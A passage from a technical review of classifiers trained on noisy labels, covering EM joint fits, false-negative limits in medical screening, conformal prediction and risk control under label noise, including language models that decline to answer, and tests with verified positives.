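2. For each case, calculate the probability of each true class, given its features and its recorded label (the E-step).
3. Treat these probabilities as fractional cases, and update the class shares, T and the coefficients (the M-step).
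4. Repeat until the log-likelihood rises by less than a small amount, such as one millionth.

In the E-step, the probability that a case is truly positive is proportional to π·L times the chance that a true positive gets the recorded label. The probability that it is truly negative is proportional to (1 − π) times the chance that a true negative gets that label.

This example uses four patients and a current guess of π = 50%, ρ₊ = 20%, ρ₋ = 10% and log L = 2x − 2. Because π is 50%, the class shares cancel.

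| Patient | Score | L | Recorded label | Ill term | Healthy term | Probability of being ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | Positive | 7.39 × 0.8 = 5.91 | 0.1 | 98.3% |
| B | 0 | 0.135 | Positive | 0.135 × 0.8 = 0.108 | 0.1 | 52.0% |
| C | 1 | 1 | Negative | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.9 | 18.2% |
| D | −1 | 0.018 | Negative | 0.018 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 0.9 | 0.4% |

Patient B has a positive record but a low score, so the algorithm is almost undecided about the label.

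The M-step adds up the last column, which counts the four patients as 1.69 ill people, so the new π is 1.69/4 = 42%. Patients C and D contribute 0.19 of those 1.69, so the new ρ₊ is 11%. Patients A and B contribute 0.50 of the 2.31 healthy people, so the new ρ₋ is 21%.

The algorithm estimates the coefficients with a weighted logistic regression in which every patient appears twice. Patient B appears once as ill with a weight of 0.52 and once as healthy with a weight of 0.48. The regression's intercept also reflects the class shares, so subtracting log(π/(1 − π)) from it gives γ. Any standard statistics package can do this step.

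Zhang and colleagues prove that no round lowers the likelihood. They also prove that the errors of the best-fitting estimates shrink in proportion to 1/√n and are approximately normal in large samples. The second proof assumes that the true error rates lie strictly between their limits. If ρ₋ is exactly zero, its estimate can err only upwards, which is the dangerous direction.

### From the estimates to a threshold

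With two classes, the fitted model ranks cases by their estimated probability of disease. The estimated FNR at a threshold is the sum of these probabilities for the people below it, divided by the sum for everyone. If the probabilities of 10,000 people add up to 1,000, a clinic with a 5% limit raises the threshold until the probabilities of the people below it add up to 50. This step does not use the recorded labels directly or set any cases aside.

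Several classes require the solver of Tian and Feng. It gives each limited class k a penalty λ_k and assigns a case to the class with the largest value of

P(class k | features) × (w_k + λ_k)/(share of class k),

where w_k is the weight of that class's error in the objective. Classes without a limit have no penalty. Zhang and colleagues insert their estimates of the true class probabilities and shares.

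To find the penalties, the solver uses a dual function G. For given penalties, G is the lowest value that any classifier can achieve for

objective + Σ λ_k·(error of class k − α_k).

If a classifier meets every limit, each added term is zero or negative, so G cannot exceed that classifier's objective. G is therefore a lower bound on the best objective achievable within the limits, and the solver looks for the penalties that maximize it. G is concave, so the search cannot get stuck on a lower peak. G's derivatives are hard to calculate from a sample, so Tian and Feng use search methods that only compare values of G.

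The running example minimizes the FPR with one limit, an FNR of at most 5%. The classifier flags a case when λL is at least 1. At the best threshold of 0.355, L is 0.275, so λ is 3.63. Lowering the FNR by another percentage point would therefore raise the FPR by about 3.6 points.

We can also use the same function to detect incompatible limits. Suppose we add the 20% limit on the FPR. With penalties of 18.2 on the FNR and 4 on the FPR, the best threshold is still 0.355, and G is 0.361 + 4 × (0.361 − 0.2) = 1.006. Any classifier that met both limits would have an FPR of at least G, but an FPR cannot exceed 1, so the limits are incompatible. Raising both penalties in proportion would increase G indefinitely.

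Zhang and colleagues mistakenly write that incompatible limits give a value *smaller* than 1, rather than larger. The cut-off also has to match the objective. In their simulation (c), the objective is the sum of three error rates and could reach 3, so a value above 1 does not prove that the limits are incompatible. They also search only penalties up to 200. If some classifier has an objective of 0.5 and exceeds the limits by a total of 0.25 percentage points, G cannot rise above 1 within that range, and the check will not detect that the limits are incompatible.

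The solver finds the best classifier only if the highest lower bound equals the best achievable objective, a property called strong duality. For continuous features and compatible limits, Tian and Feng prove that strong duality holds exactly when some set of penalties yields a classifier that meets the limits. With discrete features, strong duality can fail because many cases tie, and the best solution may have to classify some of the tied cases at random.

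Zhang and colleagues use the version of the solver that estimates G from the model's own probabilities. They choose it because it does not split the sample, but it relies more heavily on the model. Tian and Feng also extend the solver to limits on particular confusions, such as calling a severe case healthy. Each possible mistake then has its own penalty.

### Results with two classes

Zhang and colleagues reused the simulation settings of Yao and colleagues, with 1,000 to 5,000 recorded cases per class and 500 repetitions. In case A, the features are normal with equal covariances, so the density ratio model is correct. The table shows results for 5,000 recorded cases per class, a 5% limit, p = 0.95 and q = 0.05. The last column is calculated from the simulated distributions.

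| Method | Average FNR | Average FPR | Lowest possible FPR at that FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.7% | 45.9% | 45.4% |
| Umbrella with known noise | 3.9% | 31.9% | 31.8% |
| Joint fit | 5.0% | 27.8% | 27.7% |

The last two columns are nearly equal, so all three methods rank cases about as well as possible. They differ only in where they put the threshold. The umbrella method's extra four points of FPR come from its safety margin, which the joint fit does not have.

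The joint fit handles heavier noise well when its model is right. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, its FPR is 27.9%, while the naive method's rises to 62.2%. The joint fit also needs less data than the umbrella method, whose margin is wider in small samples. With 1,000 recorded cases per class and the milder noise, the joint fit's FPR is still 27.8%, compared with 39.8% for the umbrella method.

The other two cases break the model. In case B, the features are uniform over two overlapping circles, so L is constant where the circles overlap and zero or infinite elsewhere. In case C, they follow heavy-tailed t-distributions. With the same settings as in the table above, the results were:

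| Data | Naive: FNR, FPR | Umbrella with known noise: FNR, FPR | Joint fit: FNR, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, circles | 0.4%, 23.0% | 3.9%, 15.4% | 5.1%, 13.7% |
| C, heavy tails | 1.9%, 51.4% | 3.9%, 36.9% | 6.0%, 28.3% |

In case B the wrong model does little harm. In case C the average FNR is a fifth above the 5% limit, and more data barely helps. The average is 6.2% with 1,000 recorded cases per class and 6.0% with 5,000. Zhang and colleagues call the excess "well within acceptable limits", although both averages are over the limit. With a 10% limit, the average FNR stays at about 11%.

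The likely cause is that log L flattens for extreme cases when both classes have heavy tails. A straight-line model fits this flattening as label noise, so it overestimates the noise and sets the threshold too high.

### An average at the limit is not a guarantee

The theorem for two classes bounds the true FNR by α plus a term that shrinks like 1/√n. It does not give the constant in that term, so a hospital cannot calculate how far over the limit its classifier might be. For several classes, the theorem of Zhang and colleagues shows only that the excess vanishes, without a rate.

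Even when the model is right, an average FNR equal to the limit means that roughly half of the individual classifiers exceed it. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the two-class joint fit exceeded the limit, but the spread in their multiclass results allows a rough estimate. In simulation (a), with 5,000 training cases and a 10% limit on one class, that class's error averaged 10.1% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, 54% of the classifiers exceeded the limit, 18% by more than a point. With 25,000 cases the standard deviation falls to 0.6 points, but about half of the classifiers still exceed the limit.

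The missing safety margin causes this, not label noise. With clean labels, the same solver's classifiers average a 10.1% false-negative rate at the smaller size, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so about 55% of them also exceed the limit.

Zhang and colleagues respond that their estimates can be combined with other ways of setting the threshold. In an appendix, they estimate p and q with the joint fit and use them in the noise-adjusted umbrella algorithm. They write that this gives the same guarantee that Yao and colleagues obtained. That doesn't follow, because Yao and colleagues' theorem requires values that are exact or understate the noise, and an estimate overstates it about half the time.

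The simulations are more encouraging than this objection suggests, as long as the model is right. These are the violation rates for a 5% limit, δ = 5%, p = 0.95 and q = 0.05:

| Recorded cases per class | A, known noise | A, estimated | B, known noise | B, estimated | C, known noise | C, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 3.6% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| 2,000 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 20.4% |
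| 5,000 | 7.4% | 5.8% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 5.8% | 39.4% |

In case A, estimating the noise works about as well as knowing it. Averaged over both noise levels and all three sample sizes, the violation rate is 4.9% for a δ of 5% and 11.4% for a δ of 10%, compared with 5.0% and 9.8% when the noise is known. The estimates of p and q are evidently much more precise than those Yao and colleagues tried, which makes sense because the joint fit uses every case and the correct model. With 5,000 recorded cases per class, the FPR is 32.0%, so the advantage over the umbrella method disappears once the classifier has to keep the limit reliably.

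Case C shows the pattern of overstated noise from the previous section, with violations becoming more frequent as the sample grows. With a 10% limit and δ = 10%, the rates are 25% at 1,000 cases per class and 31% at 2,000. Inputs that overstated the noise by two points gave 32% and 46% in the simulation by Yao and colleagues, so the error in p and q here is probably less than two points. In case B the joint fit seems to understate the noise, which protects the limit and raises the FPR only from 15.4% to 16.2%. (The appendix describes the model as correct in case B, but the main text rightly says that it is not.)

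A more cautious combination would treat the fit like an audit, using the approximate normality of the estimates to give the umbrella algorithm confidence bounds on p and q. Zhang and colleagues do not test this. The bounds would allow for sampling error in p and q, but they would not help if the model is wrong, as in case C.

### Results with several classes

In the multiclass experiments, Zhang and colleagues compare the joint fit with the same solver trained on clean labels. The table gives average true errors, with the limits in brackets. The simulations have 25,000 training cases. The objective is the error of the third class in (a), the overall error in (b), and the sum of all three errors in (c). For Landsat it is apparently the average of all six errors, and for the beans it is the average error of the four classes without a limit.

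| Data | Wrong labels | Limited classes, joint fit | Limited classes, clean labels | Objective, joint fit | Objective, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation (a) | 6.7% | 10.0% (10%), 15.0% (15%) | 10.0%, 15.0% | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Simulation (b) | 7.5% | 6.6% (10%), 5.0% (5%) | 6.6%, 5.0% | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Simulation (c) | 6.7% | 10.3% (10%), 10.7% (12%) | 10.3%, 10.6% | 0.800 | 0.790 |
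| Landsat | 4.2% | 11.1% (20%), 8.1% (10%) | 10.4%, 8.4% | 0.249 | 0.233 |
| Landsat | 16.7% | 8.6% (20%), 10.0% (10%) | 10.4%, 8.4% | 0.310 | 0.233 |
| Dry beans | 4.3% | 0.4% (5%), 0.3% (1%), 1.9% (3%) | 0.5%, 0.8%, 2.0% | 0.322 | 0.285 |
| Dry beans | 17.1% | 0.5% (5%), 0.1% (1%), 1.5% (3%) | 0.5%, 0.8%, 2.0% | 0.469 | 0.285 |

In the simulations, where the model is correct by design, the joint fit performs almost as well as a fit to clean labels. Its coefficient estimates also keep improving as the sample grows, while those from a naive fit do not. Its main drawback is instability in small samples. In simulation (c) with 5,000 cases, the standard deviation of the objective is 0.147, compared with 0.078 for clean labels.

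On the real data, the joint fit avoids the naive method's near-total failure on the classes without limits, but its objective gets worse as the noise increases. For the beans, the average error on those classes rises from 32% to 47%. The logistic model is presumably only an approximation for the real data, and the noise was artificial and class-conditional, so these experiments test the joint fit with a wrong class model but not with a wrong noise model.

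The Landsat errors are also uncertain despite the 100 repetitions, because each repetition drew new label noise but used the same 2,000 test pixels. Only about 220 of those pixels belong to the class with the 10% limit, so the standard error from the choice of test pixels is about 2 points. An average error of 10.0% therefore gives little assurance that the true error is within the limit.

The bean results point to a problem in the solver that is unrelated to noise. Barbunya beans have a 5% limit and no weight in the objective. Without a penalty, the solver would never choose that class, so the penalty must be positive. Under strong duality, a limit with a positive penalty holds with equality, so the error should be about 5%, but it is 0.5% even with clean labels. The solver calculates errors from the model's own probabilities, which are probably underconfident because regularization shrinks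 the regression coefficients. The search may also have stopped too early. Either way, the classifier loses accuracy on other beans by keeping the Barbunya error further below the limit than required.

### Choosing the features

The choice of g(x) determines what the model treats as noise. If g(x) is too simple, the model can attribute a real bend in log L to wrong labels, as probably happened in case C. If g(x) is too flexible, it can fit the bends that wrong labels cause, and the noise rates are again almost undetermined. A test of fit on the recorded labels can reveal the first problem but helps little with the second.

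Zhang and colleagues use the raw features in most of their experiments and report good results. For images, they suggest using features from a pretrained network or learning g(x) from the data, but they test neither. Redundant features are less of a problem. If two features always add up to the same constant, many sets of coefficients give the same L, but dropping one of them fixes this.

Disease that doesn't show in the features is a more serious problem. In the earlier example where every label is correct but 15% of ill people score like healthy people, the joint fit with g(x) = x would make the same mistake as maximal denoising. It would count those 15% as healthy people with wrong labels and give an FNR of 5.0% instead of 13.8%.

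### Weak signals and local optima

Even with the right features, the data may contain little information about the noise. Suppose the probability of disease follows a logistic curve with a slope of 0.5, centred at zero, and 10% of the labels in each class are wrong. For scores between −2 and 2, the probability of a positive label is then within about half a percentage point of a noise-free curve with a slope of 0.4. Telling the two curves apart would take many thousands of cases near the ends of that range. The classes in case A are 2.2 standard deviations apart, so its good results are weak evidence that the method would work for diseases that are harder to detect.

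The EM algorithm can also settle on the wrong answer. The likelihood may have several peaks, so Zhang and colleagues recommend running the algorithm from several starting points and keeping the result with the highest likelihood. Repeated runs cannot rule out a solution with the classes swapped, in which "ill" means healthy and "healthy" means ill, because its likelihood is the same. Starting from mostly correct labels and checking that p exceeds q should prevent the swap.

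The algorithm can use a known upper limit on the noise rate, which the umbrella method cannot. If a quality report states that at most 5% of healthy people have a positive record, the M-step can cap ρ₋ at 5%. When an update would exceed the cap, the algorithm sets ρ₋ to 5%. If the cap is correct, it limits how far the algorithm can overestimate the noise, though smaller overestimates are still possible.

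Zhang and colleagues also describe a penalty that works like adding imaginary cases with correct labels. If the algorithm estimates that 1,000 people are positive and that 300 of them were recorded as negative, adding 100 such cases lowers ρ₊ from 30% to 27%. They propose the penalty for numerical stability, but it is also useful for a false-negative limit, because applying it to healthy people lowers ρ₋, which is the safe direction.

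### Faint positives again

The method assumes class-conditional noise, and Zhang and colleagues leave feature-dependent noise to future work. The joint fit does not protect against missing faint positives, and it may fit the records perfectly while exceeding the false-negative limit.

For example, suppose the disease is rare and radiologists never record a healthy person as positive. They record an ill person with score x as positive with probability exp(0.2(x − 4)), up to a maximum of 1. This probability is 45% at a score of 0, 67% at 2 and 100% from 4 upwards. The scores of recorded positives then follow N(2.2,1) almost exactly, instead of N(2,1), and the scores of recorded negatives are still close to N(0,1).

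These two distributions satisfy the density ratio model with g(x) = x and no false positive records. The joint fit would therefore estimate p at about 100% and set the threshold at 2.2 − 1.645 = 0.555. The estimated FNR would be 5.0%, but the true FNR is 7.4%. The naive method would have the same error. Adding features to g(x) would not help, because the records already fit the model. A larger sample from the same radiologists would not help either.

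## Prediction sets and risk control calibrated on noisy labels

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of labels that contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A doctor might receive a short list of possible diagnoses. For a single disease, the method sets the same kind of threshold as the umbrella algorithm, so wrong labels affect it in the same way.

### From scores to sets

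The standard version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train a model on part of the data, and hold out n calibration cases.
2. Give each calibration case a score that is high when its label fits badly. A common choice is 1 minus the model's probability for that label.
3. Use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th lowest of these scores as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new case, output every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

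If all cases come from the same population, the score of the new case's true label is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The probability that the set contains the true label, called coverage, is therefore at least 1 − α for any model.

Coverage is an average over all cases, so it can be high for a rare disease even if the prediction sets miss every ill person. The per-class version fixes this by setting a separate threshold for each label, using only the calibration cases with that label.

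For the label "ill", the rule in step 3 sets the per-class threshold at the k-th lowest classifier score among the ill calibration cases, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down, because the fit score falls as the classifier's score rises. A clinic that flags everyone whose set contains "ill" is therefore using an ordinary threshold classifier. With 500 ill calibration cases and a 5% limit, k is 25, whereas the umbrella algorithm with δ = 5% uses the 17th lowest score. Using the 25th keeps the average FNR at 5.0%, but the true FNR exceeds the limit in about 47% of repetitions.

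Conformal risk control gives the same k when each case has one label, but it also handles cases with several true labels, such as an X-ray with several findings. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) applies it to photographs of everyday scenes. The system lists every object whose estimated probability is above a threshold chosen to keep the average share of missed objects at or below 10%.

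This FNR is an average over images, so it can differ from the share of all objects missed. If the system finds all ten objects in one photograph and misses the only object in another, this FNR is 50%, although the system missed one of the 11 objects.

### The case for ignoring the noise

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, argued that standard conformal prediction still covers the true label unless the noise is adversarial, and that correcting for noise is usually unnecessary. The longer journal version, *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* by Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues (2024), makes the more careful claim that coverage stays at or above the target when the noise is "dispersive", meaning that it makes the labels more variable.

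The general condition is that the recorded label's score falls at or below any given threshold no more often than the true label's score does. The threshold calibrated on the recorded labels is then at least as high as it should be, so any error makes the sets too large rather than too small. Nobody can check the condition directly, because the true labels' scores are unknown.

Einbinder and colleagues give a more concrete version for K classes. For every case, the noise must pull each label's probability towards 1/K without changing which labels are more likely than others, and the prediction set must contain the most likely labels. Such noise moves probability out of the set, so the true coverage is at least as high as the recorded coverage.

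Their experiments mostly support this:

- **One annotator instead of fifty.** They calibrated on a single person's labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs, about 5% of which differed from the majority vote of some 50 people. With a 90% target, coverage of the majority vote rose to about 93%.
- **Simulated noise.** They changed 5% of labels in artificial data with ten classes. Coverage rose to about 94% when the wrong labels were random, and it also rose when the errors followed the confusions of an ideal classifier. It fell below 90% when they relabelled the rarest class as the most common one.
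- **Several objects per photograph.** They asked people to relabel 117 photographs, and on average these annotators missed or wrongly added 1.75 objects per photograph. Risk control calibrated on 105 of the photographs still kept the true FNR within its limit.
- **Polyps.** They changed each pixel's label with probability 10%, either independently or in whole rectangles, and the true FNR again stayed within its limit.

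These results are much less reassuring for a disease than for everyday photographs. In the polyp experiment, if a polyp fills 10% of an image, changing the labels of 10% of the pixels at random means that half of the pixels recorded as polyp are actually background. The recorded-FNR identity already implies that such contamination makes the threshold too cautious. Real annotators probably make more mistakes at the edges of a polyp.

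The experiments with human errors have a similar limitation. Einbinder and colleagues combined photographs in groups of four, using human labels of which 25% or 40% were wrong. Each photograph has one label, so every mistake replaces a true positive label with a false one. The model usually gives the false label a low score, which counts as a recorded miss and makes the threshold more cautious. When a positive label requires a biopsy, the records omit some true cases without adding false ones, so they lack this offsetting effect.

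The theory has the same gap. One of its results for the FNR allows label errors to depend on the image, as they might for faint tumours, but only if the number of recorded positives never varies for a given image. With a single yes-or-no label, this means that a given image always gets the same recorded label. If the chance of an error must also be below one half for each image, there can be no errors.

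Missed cases of a rare disease are not dispersive, because they move the chance of a positive record further from one half. If a patient has a 3% risk and the records miss 30% of ill people at random, with no false positives, the chance of a positive record is 2.1%. "Adversarial" is a misleading name for the exceptions, since Einbinder and colleagues themselves describe relabelling the rarest class as the most common one as "not uncommon in medical applications".

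### When coverage falls short

Sesia, Wang and Tong (2024), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, measure the error in coverage without assuming anything about the noise. For class k and threshold t, they define

Δ_k(t) = (share of true members of k with a score at or below t) − (the same share for recorded members).

The true coverage of class k is then at least 1 − α plus the average of Δ_k at the chosen threshold, and exceeds that value by at most 1/(n_k + 1), where n_k is the number of calibration cases recorded as class k. The sets cover too often when Δ_k is positive and too rarely when it is negative.

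For ill people, Δ is the recorded FNR minus the true FNR. In the running example with a 5% limit, Δ is +4.4 points when 15% of the recorded positives are random healthy people, so coverage is 99.4%. When radiologists overlook half of the positives who score under 1, Δ is −4.2 points and coverage is 90.8%.

Under class-conditional noise, Sesia and colleagues prove that Δ_k cannot be negative if, at every threshold, true members of class k pass at least as often as members of any other class. With two classes, the score only has to be better than chance at every threshold, but with more classes the condition can fail. Suppose 30% of the cases recorded as cancer are benign lumps, all of which score high enough to pass the threshold. If 95% of the recorded cancers pass, only about 93% of the true cancers do, because 0.7 × 0.929 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.95.

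Coverage averaged over all classes can fall below its target even with two classes and random errors. Suppose that 8% of people are ill, the records miss half of them at random, and the features contain no information. The model gives everyone a 4% chance of a positive record, so 96% of calibration labels have a score of 0.04 and the rest have 0.96. With a 95% target, the threshold is 0.04 and every set contains only "healthy". The recorded coverage is 96%, but the true coverage is 92%. With correct labels for training and calibration, the threshold would be 0.92 and every set would contain both labels.

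The two papers agree on the mathematics, since both compare the scores of true and recorded labels, but they differ on which kinds of noise to expect. The audits described earlier often found missed cases, especially faint ones, so when setting a screening limit it is safer to assume that coverage can be either too high or too low.

### Correcting the coverage

If the noise is class-conditional and the transition matrix T is known, the recorded labels are enough to calculate the true coverage at any threshold. Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, use a table A. Its entry in row ℓ and column i is the share of all cases that have recorded label i and a set containing label ℓ. With A_true for the same table based on true labels,

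A = A_true·T, so true coverage = sum of the diagonal of A·T⁻¹.

For a limit on one class, only that class's diagonal entry matters. In the running example, let 10% of people be ill, and let the error rates be 30% for ill people and 2% for healthy ones. At the threshold of 0.355, 7.30% of all people are flagged with a positive record and 34.72% are flagged with a negative one. The first column of T⁻¹ contains 1.441 and −0.0294, so the share of people who are flagged and truly ill is

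1.441 × 7.30% − 0.0294 × 34.72% = 9.5%.

Since 10% are ill, the classifier catches 95% of them, which is correct.

Sesia and colleagues invert the table of true-class shares within each recorded class rather than T. With two classes, their estimate of Δ for ill people equals the correction in the noise-adjusted umbrella algorithm, so it has the same weakness when the inputs overstate the noise.

Penso and Goldberger (2024), in *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, correct the score instead of the threshold. They report that, on medical images, their prediction sets are much smaller than those of earlier methods and still reach the required coverage, but their method also requires knowing the noise level.

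Exact knowledge of T is realistic when the errors are deliberate. In label differential privacy, people or software randomize labels with known probabilities to protect individuals. One such scheme keeps a label with probability 1 − ε and otherwise replaces it with a random draw from all K labels. The matrix identity then becomes

true coverage = (recorded coverage − ε × average set size/K)/(1 − ε).

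Penso and colleagues tested this kind of noise with ε = 20% and a 90% target, across 1,000 random splits of each dataset. The table shows average set sizes for one common score.

| Data | Labels | Correct labels | Uncorrected | Corrected, no penalty | Penso and colleagues | Sesia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 6.5 | 50.5 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 100 |
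| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 14.9 | 99.7 | 14.0 | 22.6 | 200 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 16.6 | 502.6 | 16.7 | 20.9 | 1,000 |

Uncorrected sets contain about half of all labels. Even if the true coverage were 100%, the recorded coverage would be 80% plus 20% of the share of labels in the set, so the set must contain half of the labels to reach 90%. In general, the share is at least 1 − α/ε, however good the model is. This bound has the same form as the earlier lower bound on the naive FPR.

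The correction nearly restores the original set sizes. But without a penalty for sampling error, coverage averages 89.4% to 90.1%, so roughly half of the calibration sets probably give coverage below 90%. Penso and colleagues treat this as reaching the required coverage, which is true only on average.

### The penalty for a finite sample

The last two columns of the table include a penalty for sampling error, which the methods add to the target coverage. For Penso and colleagues, it is

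√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) × (1 + ε)/(1 − ε),

where n is the number of calibration cases and δ the tolerated chance of failure. The penalty is 1.9 points for ImageNet with 25,000 calibration images and δ = 0.1%. It does not depend on the number of classes, whereas the penalty of Sesia and colleagues is 46.6 points in the same setting. A target of 90% plus 46.6 points exceeds 100%, so every set must contain all 1,000 labels.

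This advantage holds only for uniform noise. Penso and colleagues state that for a general transition matrix none of the penalties, including their own, is effective. Their guarantee is also for average coverage over all classes, so it doesn't limit the FNR for any one disease. But it holds with high probability, as a hospital needs, whereas the penalty of Sesia and colleagues guarantees coverage only on average over calibration sets.

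For a limit on class k, the penalty of Sesia and colleagues is

c(n_k) + (2W/√n*) × min{K√(π/2), 1/√n* + √(log(2K·n*)/2)}.

Here n* is the size of the smallest recorded class, and c(n_k) is about 0.63/√n_k. W measures how strongly the correction relies on the other recorded classes. With two classes it is (1 − p)/(p − q), or 0.214 in the running example with p = 0.85 and q = 0.15. With a 5% limit, the results would be roughly:

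| Calibration cases per recorded class | Penalty | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.6 points | 100% |
| 2,000 | 3.5 points | 56% |
| 10,000 | 1.6 points | 43% |

With 500 cases, the penalty exceeds the 5% limit, so the method has to flag everyone. The adjusted umbrella algorithm has an FPR of about 47% with 500 candidate thresholds, but only because in practice it does not account for sampling error in the correction.

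Sesia and colleagues also propose an "optimistic" variant that never sets a more cautious threshold than the uncorrected method does. It performed well in their simulations, but the proof requires Δ to be at least about as large as the penalty at every threshold. Because Δ is zero at a threshold so extreme that everyone passes or nobody does, the condition, read literally, fails for any realistic sample size. It presumably needs to hold only near the thresholds the method might choose, but for now the support for this variant is mainly empirical.

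### Bounds and estimates instead of a known matrix

A second algorithm from Sesia and colleagues takes a confidence region for the noise instead of exact values and keeps the coverage guarantee. In simulations with a true ε of 20% and 10,000 calibration cases, they fixed the upper end of the interval at 20% and varied the lower end. Coverage was always valid, and the sets shrank as the lower end rose, so the useful thing to know is the minimum amount of noise, as with the umbrella algorithm.

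The region can come from a small sample of correctly labelled cases. Sesia and colleagues train a classifier and count how often it predicts each class for each recorded label and for each true label. Under class-conditional noise, comparing the two sets of counts gives the share of each true class within each recorded class.

In their simulations, treating the estimate of ε as exact worked about as well as knowing ε. The version with confidence intervals needed many correctly labelled cases before it produced clearly smaller sets than the uncorrected method. They conclude that the simple estimate works well in practice, but they judged it by average coverage, which does not show the violation rate. Yao and colleagues found that even unbiased estimates of the noise can double that rate.

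Another experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs with real human labeling errors. The correction assumed that all wrong labels were equally likely, although people rarely confuse a cat with a truck. It made the prediction sets smaller, and they still reached 90% coverage. This is encouraging for average coverage with balanced classes, but the experiment did not test the method on a disease that people miss when it is faint.

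Sesia and colleagues argue against calibrating on the correctly labelled cases alone because there may be too few to set a threshold for every class. That is a good reason when there are many classes, but a single false-negative limit of 5% with δ = 5% needs only 59 verified positives.

### When labels arrive one at a time

Online conformal prediction updates the threshold on the fit score after every case. If the prediction set misses the recorded label, the threshold rises by η(1 − α), where η is a step size and α is the target miss rate, so later sets are larger. If the set contains the label, the threshold falls by ηα. With a 5% target, one miss raises the threshold as much as 19 hits lower it.

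Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, show that uniform noise shifts the long-run coverage by

ε/(1 − ε) × (1 − α − average set size/K).

The shift is upwards unless the sets contain more than a fraction 1 − α of all labels, which happens only with a very poor model. The correction subtracts the expected effect of random labels from every update. On ImageNet with ε = 15% and a 90% target, it reduced the coverage error from 8.4 points to 0.2 and the average set size from 171 labels to 13. The uncorrected run had apparently not settled, because a recorded coverage of 90% would require sets of at least 333 labels.

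In screening, the classifier's decisions can affect the labels. Patients who test negative get no biopsy, so a missed cancer may be recorded as a correct negative. If a clinic updates its threshold only on recorded positives, it will see almost no misses, and each detected cancer will make the classifier slightly less likely to flag patients. Correcting for uniform label noise would not prevent this.

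### Language models that may decline to answer

Risk control can also decide when a language model should answer a question. The model declines if its uncertainty is above a threshold, and the limit applies to the error rate among the questions that it answers. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set separate thresholds for groups of questions, such as different subjects and difficulty levels. For each group they choose the highest threshold at which an upper confidence bound on the error rate is within the limit. (They try 100 thresholds, which gives a bad one many chances to pass by luck, so the guarantee is probably weaker than stated.)

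They tested three small models on multiple-choice questions in eight settings, one of them with label noise, and report that the method "degrades gracefully" under it. One would expect this if the noise is random. If 10% of the answers in the key are randomly changed to wrong options, even a model that is always right has a recorded error rate of 10%. With a 10% limit, any given threshold then passes the test with a probability of at most δ. The system declines to answer almost every question, and the few answers it gives are nearly all correct. Random noise therefore makes the system less useful but not less safe.

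A labeller that accepts plausible wrong answers has the opposite effect. If it overlooks 40% of the model's errors and never rejects a correct answer, a recorded error rate of 10% means a true rate of 16.7%. This is a realistic concern when another language model does the labelling, since language models tend to make the same mistakes. A test that changes labels at random cannot detect this problem. In the closest experiment with systematic errors, Einbinder and colleagues relabelled the rarest class as the most common, and coverage fell below its target.

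### Doing without a noise model

Some methods need other information instead of a transition matrix. *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) builds on a method that uses "privileged information", meaning features available for the existing data but not for new cases. These features have to account for which labels are wrong. In a screening archive, they might include who read the scan and how good the image was. Such features would not help with tumours that readers missed because the tumours were faint, unless they also included a measure of faintness.

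The other option is to assume only that the share of wrong labels is below some cap, and prepare for the worst case. Einbinder and colleagues describe a general adjustment of this kind but doubt that it is useful, because the size of the noise is hard to estimate. (Both versions of their paper add the adjustment to α, which would lower the coverage. It should be subtracted.)

For a false-negative limit, the worst-case bound from earlier gives a simple rule. If at most a share ρ of true positives have a negative record and at least a share p of recorded positives are truly positive, the true FNR stays within α as long as the recorded FNR is at most

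p(α − ρ)/(1 − ρ).

This holds for any pattern of errors, including when the labels omit faint tumours. With α = 5%, ρ = 2% and p = 1, the recorded FNR must be at most 3.1%. In the running example, if the missing 2% are the lowest-scoring positives, the threshold is 0.355, which is exactly right. If they are missing at random, the threshold is 0.13 and the FPR rises from 36% to 45%.

That is a moderate sacrifice for protection against case-dependent noise, but the rule works only if ρ is smaller than the limit. In the screening archive from the worked audit, an estimated 11% of true positives were recorded as negative, so with a 5% limit the only threshold that satisfies the rule flags everybody.

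## Checking the limit with verified labels

A team that cannot defend any assumption about its label errors can still test the finished classifier on verified positives, which are cases confirmed by a better source, such as a biopsy. The test works however the team trained the classifier and chose its threshold, and it needs no transition matrix or bound on the noise. The verified positives must be a random sample of all true positives, including those the original labels missed.

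### How many positives the test takes

The team fixes the classifier, including its threshold, and draws n verified positives that played no part in building it. Suppose the classifier misses m of them. If the true FNR were exactly α, the probability of m or fewer misses would be

Σ (from j = 0 to m) of C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ.

If this sum is at most 5%, the team can state with 95% confidence that the FNR is below α, because a classifier at or above the limit would do this well at most one time in 20. The threshold rule for clean labels uses the same sum, so the minimum for a 5% limit is again 59 positives. The table also shows how often a classifier that meets the limit would pass.

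| Misses allowed | Verified positives needed | Chance of passing if the FNR is 2.5% | Chance of passing if the FNR is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 40% | 87% |
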